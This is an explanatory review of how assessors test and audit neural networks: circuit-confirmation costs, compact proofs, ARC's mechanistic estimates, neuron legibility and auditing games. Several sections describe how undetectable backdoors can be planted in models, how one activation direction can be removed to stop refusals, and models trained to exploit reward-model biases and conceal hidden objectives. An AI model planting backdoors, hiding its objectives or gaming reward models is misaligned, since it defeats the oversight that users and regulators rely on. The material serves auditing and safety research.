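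They consider several other replies. Large models might be less ambiguous than toy ones, and the researchers found fewer explanations when a network had to learn up to four functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Stricter criteria could require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out. Requiring a unique explanation might also be too strict, since physicists use two formulations of mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the network.

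The last reply is correct but incomplete, because how much ambiguity an assessor can tolerate depends on the question. The two networks for Scorer B, one that multiplies and one that uses a table, both use postcode. If every explanation that survives testing includes postcode, a regulator can act on that without knowing which explanation is correct. An assessor can go wrong by stopping after finding one explanation that passes the tests but leaves postcode out.

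### What it costs to establish a claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, worked out how many trials an assessor needs to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. They consider every mechanism that would make the claim false and look for the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real network. The *information distance*, D*, is the average evidence that a single trial gives against that rival, if the assessor chooses the best mix of experiments:

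D* = max over w of the smallest Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ ‖ Qₐ)

Here wₐ is the share of trials that go to experiment a, Pₐ is the set of probabilities for its outcomes in the real network, and Qₐ is the corresponding set for a rival. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much Pₐ differs from Qₐ, and "smallest" means smallest over all rivals. An assessor who accepts a risk α of asserting a false claim needs at least ln(1/α) / D* trials on average. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

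Suppose the claim is that a certain circuit carries a model's answer in more than 90% of cases, and the true figure is 95%. The nearest figure that would make the claim false is 90%, which gives a D* of about 0.0167. With a 5% risk of error, the assessor needs at least 3.0 / 0.0167, or about 180 trials. If the true figure were 91%, only a fifth as far from 90%, D* would be about 0.00057 and the minimum would be about 5,200 trials, almost 30 times as many.

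Some claims have a D* of zero for anyone who sees only inputs and outputs. The two networks for Scorer B are an example. He and colleagues built two small random networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities for every input after a fixed delay. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

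Recording a network's units may not be enough to check an account of it if some units stay hidden. In one family of networks, two hidden units each pass on a signal imperfectly, and the recordings of the other units depend only on the product of the two hidden units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. Recording the other units for longer can't distinguish the two cases, but directly setting one of the hidden units can. An assessor who can't record the hidden units can therefore settle a claim about their individual reliabilities only by intervening on them.

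The researchers then turned to language models. They patched the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token, using pairs of similar prompts with different answers, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They defined a circuit's size as the smallest number of heads that succeeds in more than 90% of cases. By this measure, GPT-2 small needs only three heads to choose between Mary and John. Wang and colleagues described a much larger circuit, but the two results are compatible because the patched outputs already contain the results of earlier steps.

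Models with similar accuracy had quite different circuits. In ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, the finished models chose the right name 91% to 99% of the time. Two models needed one attention head, four needed two and three needed three. For the remaining model, the smallest set the researchers found had five. In the run they followed most closely, the number of heads needed changed twelve times after step 20,000, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. An assessor who has explained one version of a model therefore can't assume that the explanation holds for the next, even if the test scores are the same.

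Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and report whether it passes the threshold. This is risky when they try many circuits, since a few will do well by luck. In one study, the usual approach accepted circuits whose true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The study's own procedure, which keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, accepted none in 3,600 simulated audits.

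Finally, they tested the theory on seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. Before testing each claim, they wrote it down along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. Showing that some small circuit is enough took far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller one is, because the first needs only a single example. Ruling out every pair of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions.

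One set of claims concerned safety. In five models that refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests, the researchers needed 120 to 200 trials to confirm that removing a single direction from the activations would stop most refusals. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of the requests. Someone who only counted refusals would not have known that they depended on a single direction.

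All of these models have public weights, which let the researchers run about eight million interventions to find promising circuits and estimate their success rates, before using about 340,000 to confirm them. But they conclude that open weights make testing "cheaper, not unnecessary". Nobody can run a language model on every prompt, so even someone who can see every weight has to test a sample, and the amount of testing needed still depends on how close the claim is to being false.

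The guarantees also cover only the kind of prompt that the researchers sampled. Their prompts came from fixed formats, so a confirmed claim about choosing names in short sentences may not hold for names in a legal contract. The minimum computing power covers testing a claim that somebody has already thought of, but not finding the one input that would prove the claim false.

### What full access cannot rule out

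A dishonest developer can make that input practically impossible to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company hides a *backdoor* in the model, a secret way to reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. It could then sell approvals by telling customers how to adjust the last digits of the amount they ask for.

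The simplest version uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a routine to the model that treats part of each application as a signature and overrides the decision if the signature is valid. An assessor who can only send queries can't feasibly find an application that the original and altered models would treat differently. Someone who reads the weights might notice the checking routine, but still couldn't produce an application that triggers it.

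The stronger versions hide the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. They apply to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern in it and otherwise trains the model honestly. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish them from ordinary random numbers.

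| Version | Models it applies to | What the assessor can have without detecting it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) |
| Random cosine features | Networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | Weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are infeasible to solve |
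| Random ReLU features | Networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | Weights and training data | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network of points is infeasible |

These are proofs about what an assessor can't do, so better interpretability tools won't get around them unless the assumptions are false. But the proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone inspecting the weights apply only to very simple networks. Developers of language models train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The backdoor is also fragile in that anyone who sees one application before and after the company changes it can copy the change, which is the same for every application.

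*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a more common attack, in which the attacker installs a backdoor only by labelling some of the training examples to suit a secret rule. The attack works only if ordinary training learns the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could therefore run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker and was also impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

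This is some help to a bank that already has examples of suspicious approvals, but much less to an assessor who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor and so has no labelled examples to learn from. It also doesn't apply when a company sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

The bank could guard against such a company by choosing the random numbers itself and demanding a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model with them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. This defense also works only if the bank knows exactly which training procedure it wants, and a bank that hires an outside company for its expertise usually doesn't.

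## Measuring how much of a network has been understood

An explanation of a network's internals can pass every test and still cover only a small part of what the network does. Researchers have tried to measure how much an explanation covers. The main attempts all build on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to work out how well it performs with less effort than running it many times.

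### Shorter proofs

Running a network on every possible input and counting the right answers proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes the maximum amount of computation. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured understanding by what people can prove between these extremes. Better understanding should allow a shorter proof, or a higher guaranteed accuracy for the same amount of computation.

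Researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to read a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, few enough to test them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

An attention head in each network takes a weighted average of information about the numbers in the list, giving larger numbers more weight. Each increase of one multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so a number that is larger by five gets about 480 times as much weight. The largest number therefore usually dominates the average.

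The first shortcut relies mainly on the fact that the head takes a weighted average. Consider the list 10, 50, 30, 20. If the network gets every simpler list right that has 50 as its largest number, 20 as its last, and at most one of 10 and 30, it must get this list right too. The researchers therefore only had to consider lists with at most three different numbers, which meant checking about 64³ = 262,144 combinations of values instead of 16.8 million lists. The second shortcut uses the way the weights grow. Numbers far below the largest get almost no weight, so the researchers treated them as a group and assumed that the list contained whichever of them would push the network furthest toward a wrong answer.

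| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ (about a billion) |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) |
| Small numbers treated as a group | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (about 8,000) |

The last column counts the quantities that someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the assumptions behind the proof are right. The first shortcut cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The second cuts the computation by a further factor of 16, but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

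These guarantees hold even if the researchers have misunderstood the network. Wherever their account leaves something out, they assume the worst value it could take, so a mistaken account lowers the guarantee but never makes it false. Among the 151 networks, proofs of the same length tended to guarantee a higher accuracy for those that fitted the simple description of attention more closely. A more faithful explanation therefore tends to score better, as does a shorter one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to score explanations of a network's mechanism produced by any technique.

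Assuming the worst is also the method's main weakness. Suppose an account leaves out ten small effects, each of which could move a score by 0.1 in either direction. In practice they may mostly cancel out, but the proof has to allow for a total error of 1, which could easily exceed the gap between the scores of the right answer and the next-highest one. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that together produce the attention weights. The actual error was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretation alone wouldn't be enough to fix the proof.

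People also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a recipe for building a proof from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations at many layers with one shared set of features. The recipe follows each feature through a layer separately and adds up the results. The sum can be wrong when several features feed into the same neuron. For example, if one feature adds 5 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3, the neuron outputs 2. Taken separately, the first feature gives 5 and the second gives 0, because the neuron outputs 0 for negative inputs, so the total is 5 instead of 2.

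The researchers used errors of this kind to measure how strongly features interact, and trained crosscoders with a penalty on the interactions. In one layer of a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each token. The penalised crosscoder retained about 60% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with about 10% for an ordinary one. So an ordinary crosscoder's features, taken one at a time, explain little of what the layer does. Even with the penalty, the method gives useful guarantees only for single layers, because the errors for the whole model are too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

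### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, accepts an estimate without a guarantee. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which introduces a collection of small test networks, treats an explanation of a network as a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A mechanistic estimate comes from reasoning about the weights, not from running the network on samples. In practice, the researchers mostly estimate accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

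Scorer A provides a simple example of such an estimate. Suppose applicants have an average income band of 3 and an average of one missed payment. The average score is then 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3. If the variance is 4 for income bands and 1 for missed payments, and the two are unrelated, the variance of the score is 2² × 4 + 3² × 1 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The pass mark of 4 is therefore 0.2 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 42% of applicants score above the pass mark.

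This is an estimate of the approval rate, made without scoring any applicants. It could be wrong if people with higher incomes also miss fewer payments, because the scores would then be more spread out than the calculation assumes. A better explanation would take that into account.

ARC judges an estimate by comparing it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Suppose a network is right 95% of the time. Each random test then has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the average of 10,000 tests will typically be off by √(0.0475 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is at least that accurate using the same computation as 10,000 runs.

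ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. For every network architecture, it says, there is an estimation method that takes the weights and a suitable explanation of them, uses about as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and achieves

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

With 10,000 runs, ε is 0.01. The explanation may be as long as the list of weights, or a fixed multiple of that length. Under these conditions alone, the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

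ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In a later overview, an ARC researcher gives the working rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an initial analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and someone then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ until the researcher finds a reason in the weights for the other inputs to give 1 too.

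This makes more sense for rare failures that random queries are unlikely to hit, though it seems perverse when a hundred results agree. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate that chance by measuring each condition separately, which takes about three million samples instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ needed without that knowledge.

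### Networks that have learned nothing

In May 2026, ARC's researchers beat sampling on a class of fairly large networks, although these networks had random weights and had never been trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended the kind of calculation used above for Scorer A. They describe activations by their *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In outline, the method works like this:

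1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, so their variances are 1 and all their other cumulants are 0.
2. Where a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them, update the cumulants with a formula that is exact for sums.
3. Where a neuron turns negative numbers into zeros, replace that step with a polynomial that approximates it, and use the polynomial to estimate the new cumulants. Drop the cumulants above a chosen order.
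4. Repeat to the last layer, and read off the average output.

Tracking higher orders takes more computation but gives a better estimate in wide enough networks. The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error ε, the best version of their method needs computing time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons in each layer. Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so it is slower by a factor of n. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomials, but the experiments used ordinary networks.

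In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the existing code spends most of its running time on other steps, which the researchers expect they can speed up.

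The results for rare events matter more to an assessor. With a budget of about 5,700 runs, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. With the same budget, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than that with a typical error of less than 30%.

An assessor can't yet use this method on a real system. It treats the weights as random, but training gives them structure, and finding that structure remains unsolved. It also needs a formula for the inputs, and nobody has one for loan applications or for the questions people ask a chatbot. The result does suggest a way around the obstacle that stopped the compact proofs, which was that patternless noise builds up when researchers assume the worst about it. A random network consists entirely of such noise, yet researchers can predict its typical effect quite accurately.

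### Thirty-two weights

AlgZoo tests whether people can do the same for trained networks. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For these networks, ARC uses a second score as well, called *surprise accounting*, which counts how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

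Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of a coin toss landing the way you need it to. The selection done by training can also be measured in bits. Training selects weights that perform well from a great many that don't, and each halving of the candidates is one bit of selection. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits training used to select the network.

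The smallest of the three networks that ARC works through has 10 weights. Given two numbers, it has to pick the second-largest, which is the smaller one, and it gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries. For numbers x₀ and x₁, its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ is greater than a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ come from the weights and take different values in each of six regions of possible inputs.

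| What the researchers had to check | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the two coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions | 22 |

Two numbers agree that closely by chance about as often as 11 coin tosses in a row come up heads, so each of the two regions adds 11 bits of surprise. The explanation contains a total of about 40 bits. Very little surprise remains after the explanation, because the size of the mismatch predicts an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is what the researchers measured. Measuring that rate by sampling alone would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

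ARC concludes that it understands this network, on the grounds that training "plausibly" supplied about 40 bits of selection. Nobody has measured that number, so the final step is a judgement. The score can still rule out explanations. In deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, and an explanation that checks every region would soon need more bits than the weights contain. ARC wouldn't count such an explanation as understanding, however accurate it was.

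The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. It finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every case, and their estimate of the network's accuracy roughly matches the estimate from sampling.

The next network they studied in depth has 432 weights and 16 neurons, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what five of the neurons compute. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds it. If the list begins 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, the two neurons hold about 0.3 and 0.5 after the second number, and 0.8 and 0 after the third. Other neurons help to find what the maximum would be if one number were missing, which is the second-largest number when the missing one is the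 largest.

The researchers understood this idea well enough to build their own network around it, with 22 neurons and an accuracy of 99%. But they could not use their knowledge of the trained network to estimate its accuracy well. Most of its other 11 neurons have too many strong connections to separate in this way. The formulas for the five neurons are also approximate, and nobody has worked out their combined error. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

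### Legible neurons in very large models

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, attracted wide attention with a much more hopeful claim about much larger networks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. He reported on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*, and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand 2% to 4% of poles. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

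These figures contradict the usual view that neurons are hard to read because networks pack unrelated concepts into them. Cammarata helped to establish that view. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it was responding to a V shape that both share. He argues that most of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

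Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for him to ignore it and on how broad "one job" can be. In November, his colleagues published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It presents neurons as sparse, predictable, and easy to describe briefly, and tests its descriptions in several ways, including by using them to predict when neurons would fire.

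Outside tests give the claim partial support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at the same time in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But the same neuron can be used for unrelated topics on different occasions. One neuron adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Making a model get a fact wrong also usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

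The evidence on sparsity is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to follow a whole computation. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons for each token in the selected expert parts of one model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a reader would have to combine about twenty times as many labels for each token in the largest model as in the smallest.

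Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

### Naming the parts and predicting the whole

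Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name. By ARC's standard, researchers have explained a network only when they can use what they know to calculate its performance. In the 432-weight network, for example, ARC's researchers had formulas for five of the neurons, which are more exact than any label in English, but they still couldn't predict how often the network would be right.

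Scorer A has the same gap on a smaller scale. Someone who knows that one of its activations represents income and the other represents missed payments has named all of its parts. To predict the approval rate, they also need the size of each weight, the spread of each input, and whether high incomes go with fewer missed payments. In a large network, they would need this for millions of neurons, along with an account of how errors in the neurons' descriptions combine over dozens of layers. Cammarata himself says it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

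The researcher at ARC gives deception as an example. No single neuron can be deceptive, so an assessor could inspect every neuron in a deceptive model and find each one harmless. The deception would come from how the neurons interact.

The evidence for legible neurons also comes from running models on text. A neuron's label describes the passages that activated it, and the 2.9% rise in loss is an average over the text someone chose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admires Goodfire's work but compares it with one of the field's original aims, anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A neuron that means "Titanic" in a million passages could do something else in the one conversation that triggers a failure. Mechanistic estimates are meant to address this problem, but so far they work only on random networks and very small trained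 ones.

ARC's standard is stricter than many assessors need. A regulator who asks whether a bank's model uses postcodes doesn't have to predict its loss. If most neurons are legible, the regulator has a much better chance of finding the ones that carry postcodes and testing what happens when they change. The tiny networks in AlgZoo may also be unusually hard to understand for their size. Cammarata found that when image networks had more room, a neuron that covered many kinds of car was replaced by separate neurons for specific ones, and a network with 16 neurons doesn't have that room. But ARC reasonably replies that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who claims to understand such a model completely should be able to explain how a much smaller network does one of them.

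### An explanation that nobody can read

A more basic objection is that ARC's test doesn't measure human understanding, which ARC accepts. It expects a full explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language, and perhaps to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would take the explanation as input and return an estimate. Surprise accounting penalises long explanations, but only relative to the network, so an explanation of a model with billions of weights could score well and still be billions of bits long.

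Having such an explanation might not help a person do better on a human prediction test. In that case, the person would not understand the network by the definition that Barrett and colleagues borrow from Elgin. ARC itself describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". A high score therefore shows how well an algorithm can predict the network, and researchers should not report it as a measure of how well people understand the system.

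Someone deciding whether to release a model could still use the result. They may not need to follow the reasons for a failure rate of one in a billion if they have good grounds to trust the figure. Barrett and colleagues call such trust warranted deference. Compact proofs provide strong grounds because a single argument shows that the calculation gives a valid bound for any network of that type. A person can check that argument once and leave the arithmetic to a computer.

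ARC's estimates would provide weaker grounds, especially for an outsider. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, even full white-box access wouldn't be enough to explain the network. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, by recording each piece of structure as it forms. An assessor who arrived after training would have to rely on the developer's record.

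The estimation method would not necessarily check that record either. In the version of the principle that ARC prefers, the explanation may include claims that the method has to accept without checking, such as a claim that training happened to select an unusually unlucky set of weights. ARC has considered requiring explanations that the method can verify, but it would then have to allow extra computing time in proportion to the number of weights, or a billion times as much for a model with a billion weights.

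## Experiments that compare assessors with different access

An assessor may find a fault in a model without being able to explain the rest of it. To see how much each form of access helps, researchers run *auditing games*, in which they train a model to have a hidden trait, then ask assessors who know nothing about the trait to find it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can check the assessors' conclusions, which they could not do for an ordinary model.

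### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known auditing game, which was run at Anthropic. The model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the hidden objective of doing whatever *reward models* rate highly. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, imitating human judgements. Its scores can be wrong, so a model that pursues high scores may do things that users don't want.

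The organisers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there, and lower scores to answers that advise people to see a doctor. They trained the model on made-up documents describing all 52 biases, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new biases that appeared only in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective, because 47 separate habits would not have spread to unrewarded biases.

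Four teams then investigated the model, which usually did not reveal its objective when asked. To succeed, a team had to trace one odd habit (ending poems with verses about the poem itself) to the biases of reward models, and list more than 90% of those biases. Three teams took the decisive step of discovering the invented biases by finding the made-up documents, which were about one in 10,000 of the training texts those teams received.

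| Team | Access | What led to the documents | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Queries, then autoencoder features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no autoencoders | Queries, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found the biases | More than 14 | More than 70 |

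Team 1, a single researcher, ran the model on a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which sparse autoencoder features were active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model biases. The training passages that activated it most included the made-up documents.

Team 2 started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then looked at similar features. When the team put several of the habits into one prompt, the eighth most active feature was the one for reward-model biases.

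Team 3 could have used the weights but only queried the model. It supplied the opening words of the model's replies and collected hundreds of continuations, some of which mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Searching the training data for those words would have revealed the documents at once. Just before trying this, the team found the documents by luck, because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza.

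Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It came close at times, such as when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 1 to 10 and the average answer was 8.5. But without the training data, the team could not rule out that the developer had trained each behaviour separately.

### Internals or training data

The game is good evidence that training data helps, but it can't show how much access to the internals alone would improve on black-box access, because no team had the internals without the data. All three successful teams had training data that contained the answer in plain words, and Team 3 succeeded without using the internals.

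Team 4 also differed from the others because its members came from outside Anthropic. Its failure does not prove that queries were insufficient, because Team 3 learned of the Oxford study through queries, and the model describes the biases in detail when asked directly about that study.

The hours each team took are also a poor guide to the value of autoencoders. The organisers had planned a single team that could use them, and split it only after one member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. That member became Team 1. The rest of the group had the same tools but took longer than the team that was not allowed to use autoencoders.

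A simpler method, *semantic search*, could even have replaced the one Team 1 used. It ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. When Marks and colleagues used Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the made-up documents came 20th. The search uses a small separate model rather than the one under audit, so it can't be extracting the audited model's hidden knowledge. Team 1's feature may likewise have responded only to the subject of the sentence. The researchers accept that this weakens their game as an example of the practical value of internals.

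In later tests, researchers used autoencoders to find something that text search mostly missed. Given a reply in which the model added chocolate to a recipe, semantic search usually failed because the reply didn't mention AI, but features for reward-model biases were still active. Two of these features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in more than 90 of 100 ordinary conversations. This suggests that the network had linked its behaviour to the documents about biases. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and a team that didn't know it might not have looked there.

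Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Two ways of querying the original model had revealed its biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they almost never worked on the new one. An autoencoder trained on ordinary conversations, without the made-up documents, still had a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias. This makes it less likely that the original finding depended on training the autoencoder on those documents. However, in Llama without this training, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might well have ignored it, though the researchers did not run a game to test this.

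### Fifty-six models and one investigator

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill and luck. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. They trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in particular circumstances.

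The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and change its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it had an extra tool. It made 16 attempts on each model in each set-up, or 11,648 in all, and finished each with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate across all models |
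|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

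The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them and gives the investigator the results. The three best tools all use a helper, and all are black-box because they need only the outputs of the model being investigated. But they require an unusually open interface, since users of an ordinary chatbot can't write the start of its reply or turn off the chat format.

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the *logit lens*, which converts activations from an intermediate layer into predicted words. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Within each group, the researchers then trained some models more strongly than others not to confess.

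| Training | Average effect of the white-box tools on success |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker concealment | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations, weaker concealment | Less than 1 point |
| Documents, stronger concealment | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations, stronger concealment | Down 3.8 points |

The white-box tools improved results only on the models easiest to audit. The best black-box tool helped far more on models trained with documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of attempts when concealment was weaker and 82.6% when it was stronger. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

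Some individual effects were much larger than the averages suggest. On the easiest version of a model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder had listed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about policy. But the investigator also found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the black-box tools, so even here access to the internals was useful but not necessary.

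None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model was trained.

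AuditBench's task is also easier than the one in the game at Anthropic. An investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses identifies the behaviour, and there is no penalty for the wrong ones. Team 4 also noticed several odd behaviours, but it failed because it had to find their common cause. The success of black-box tools on AuditBench is therefore better evidence that queries can reveal odd behaviours than that they can establish their cause.

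### Good evidence that the investigator does not use

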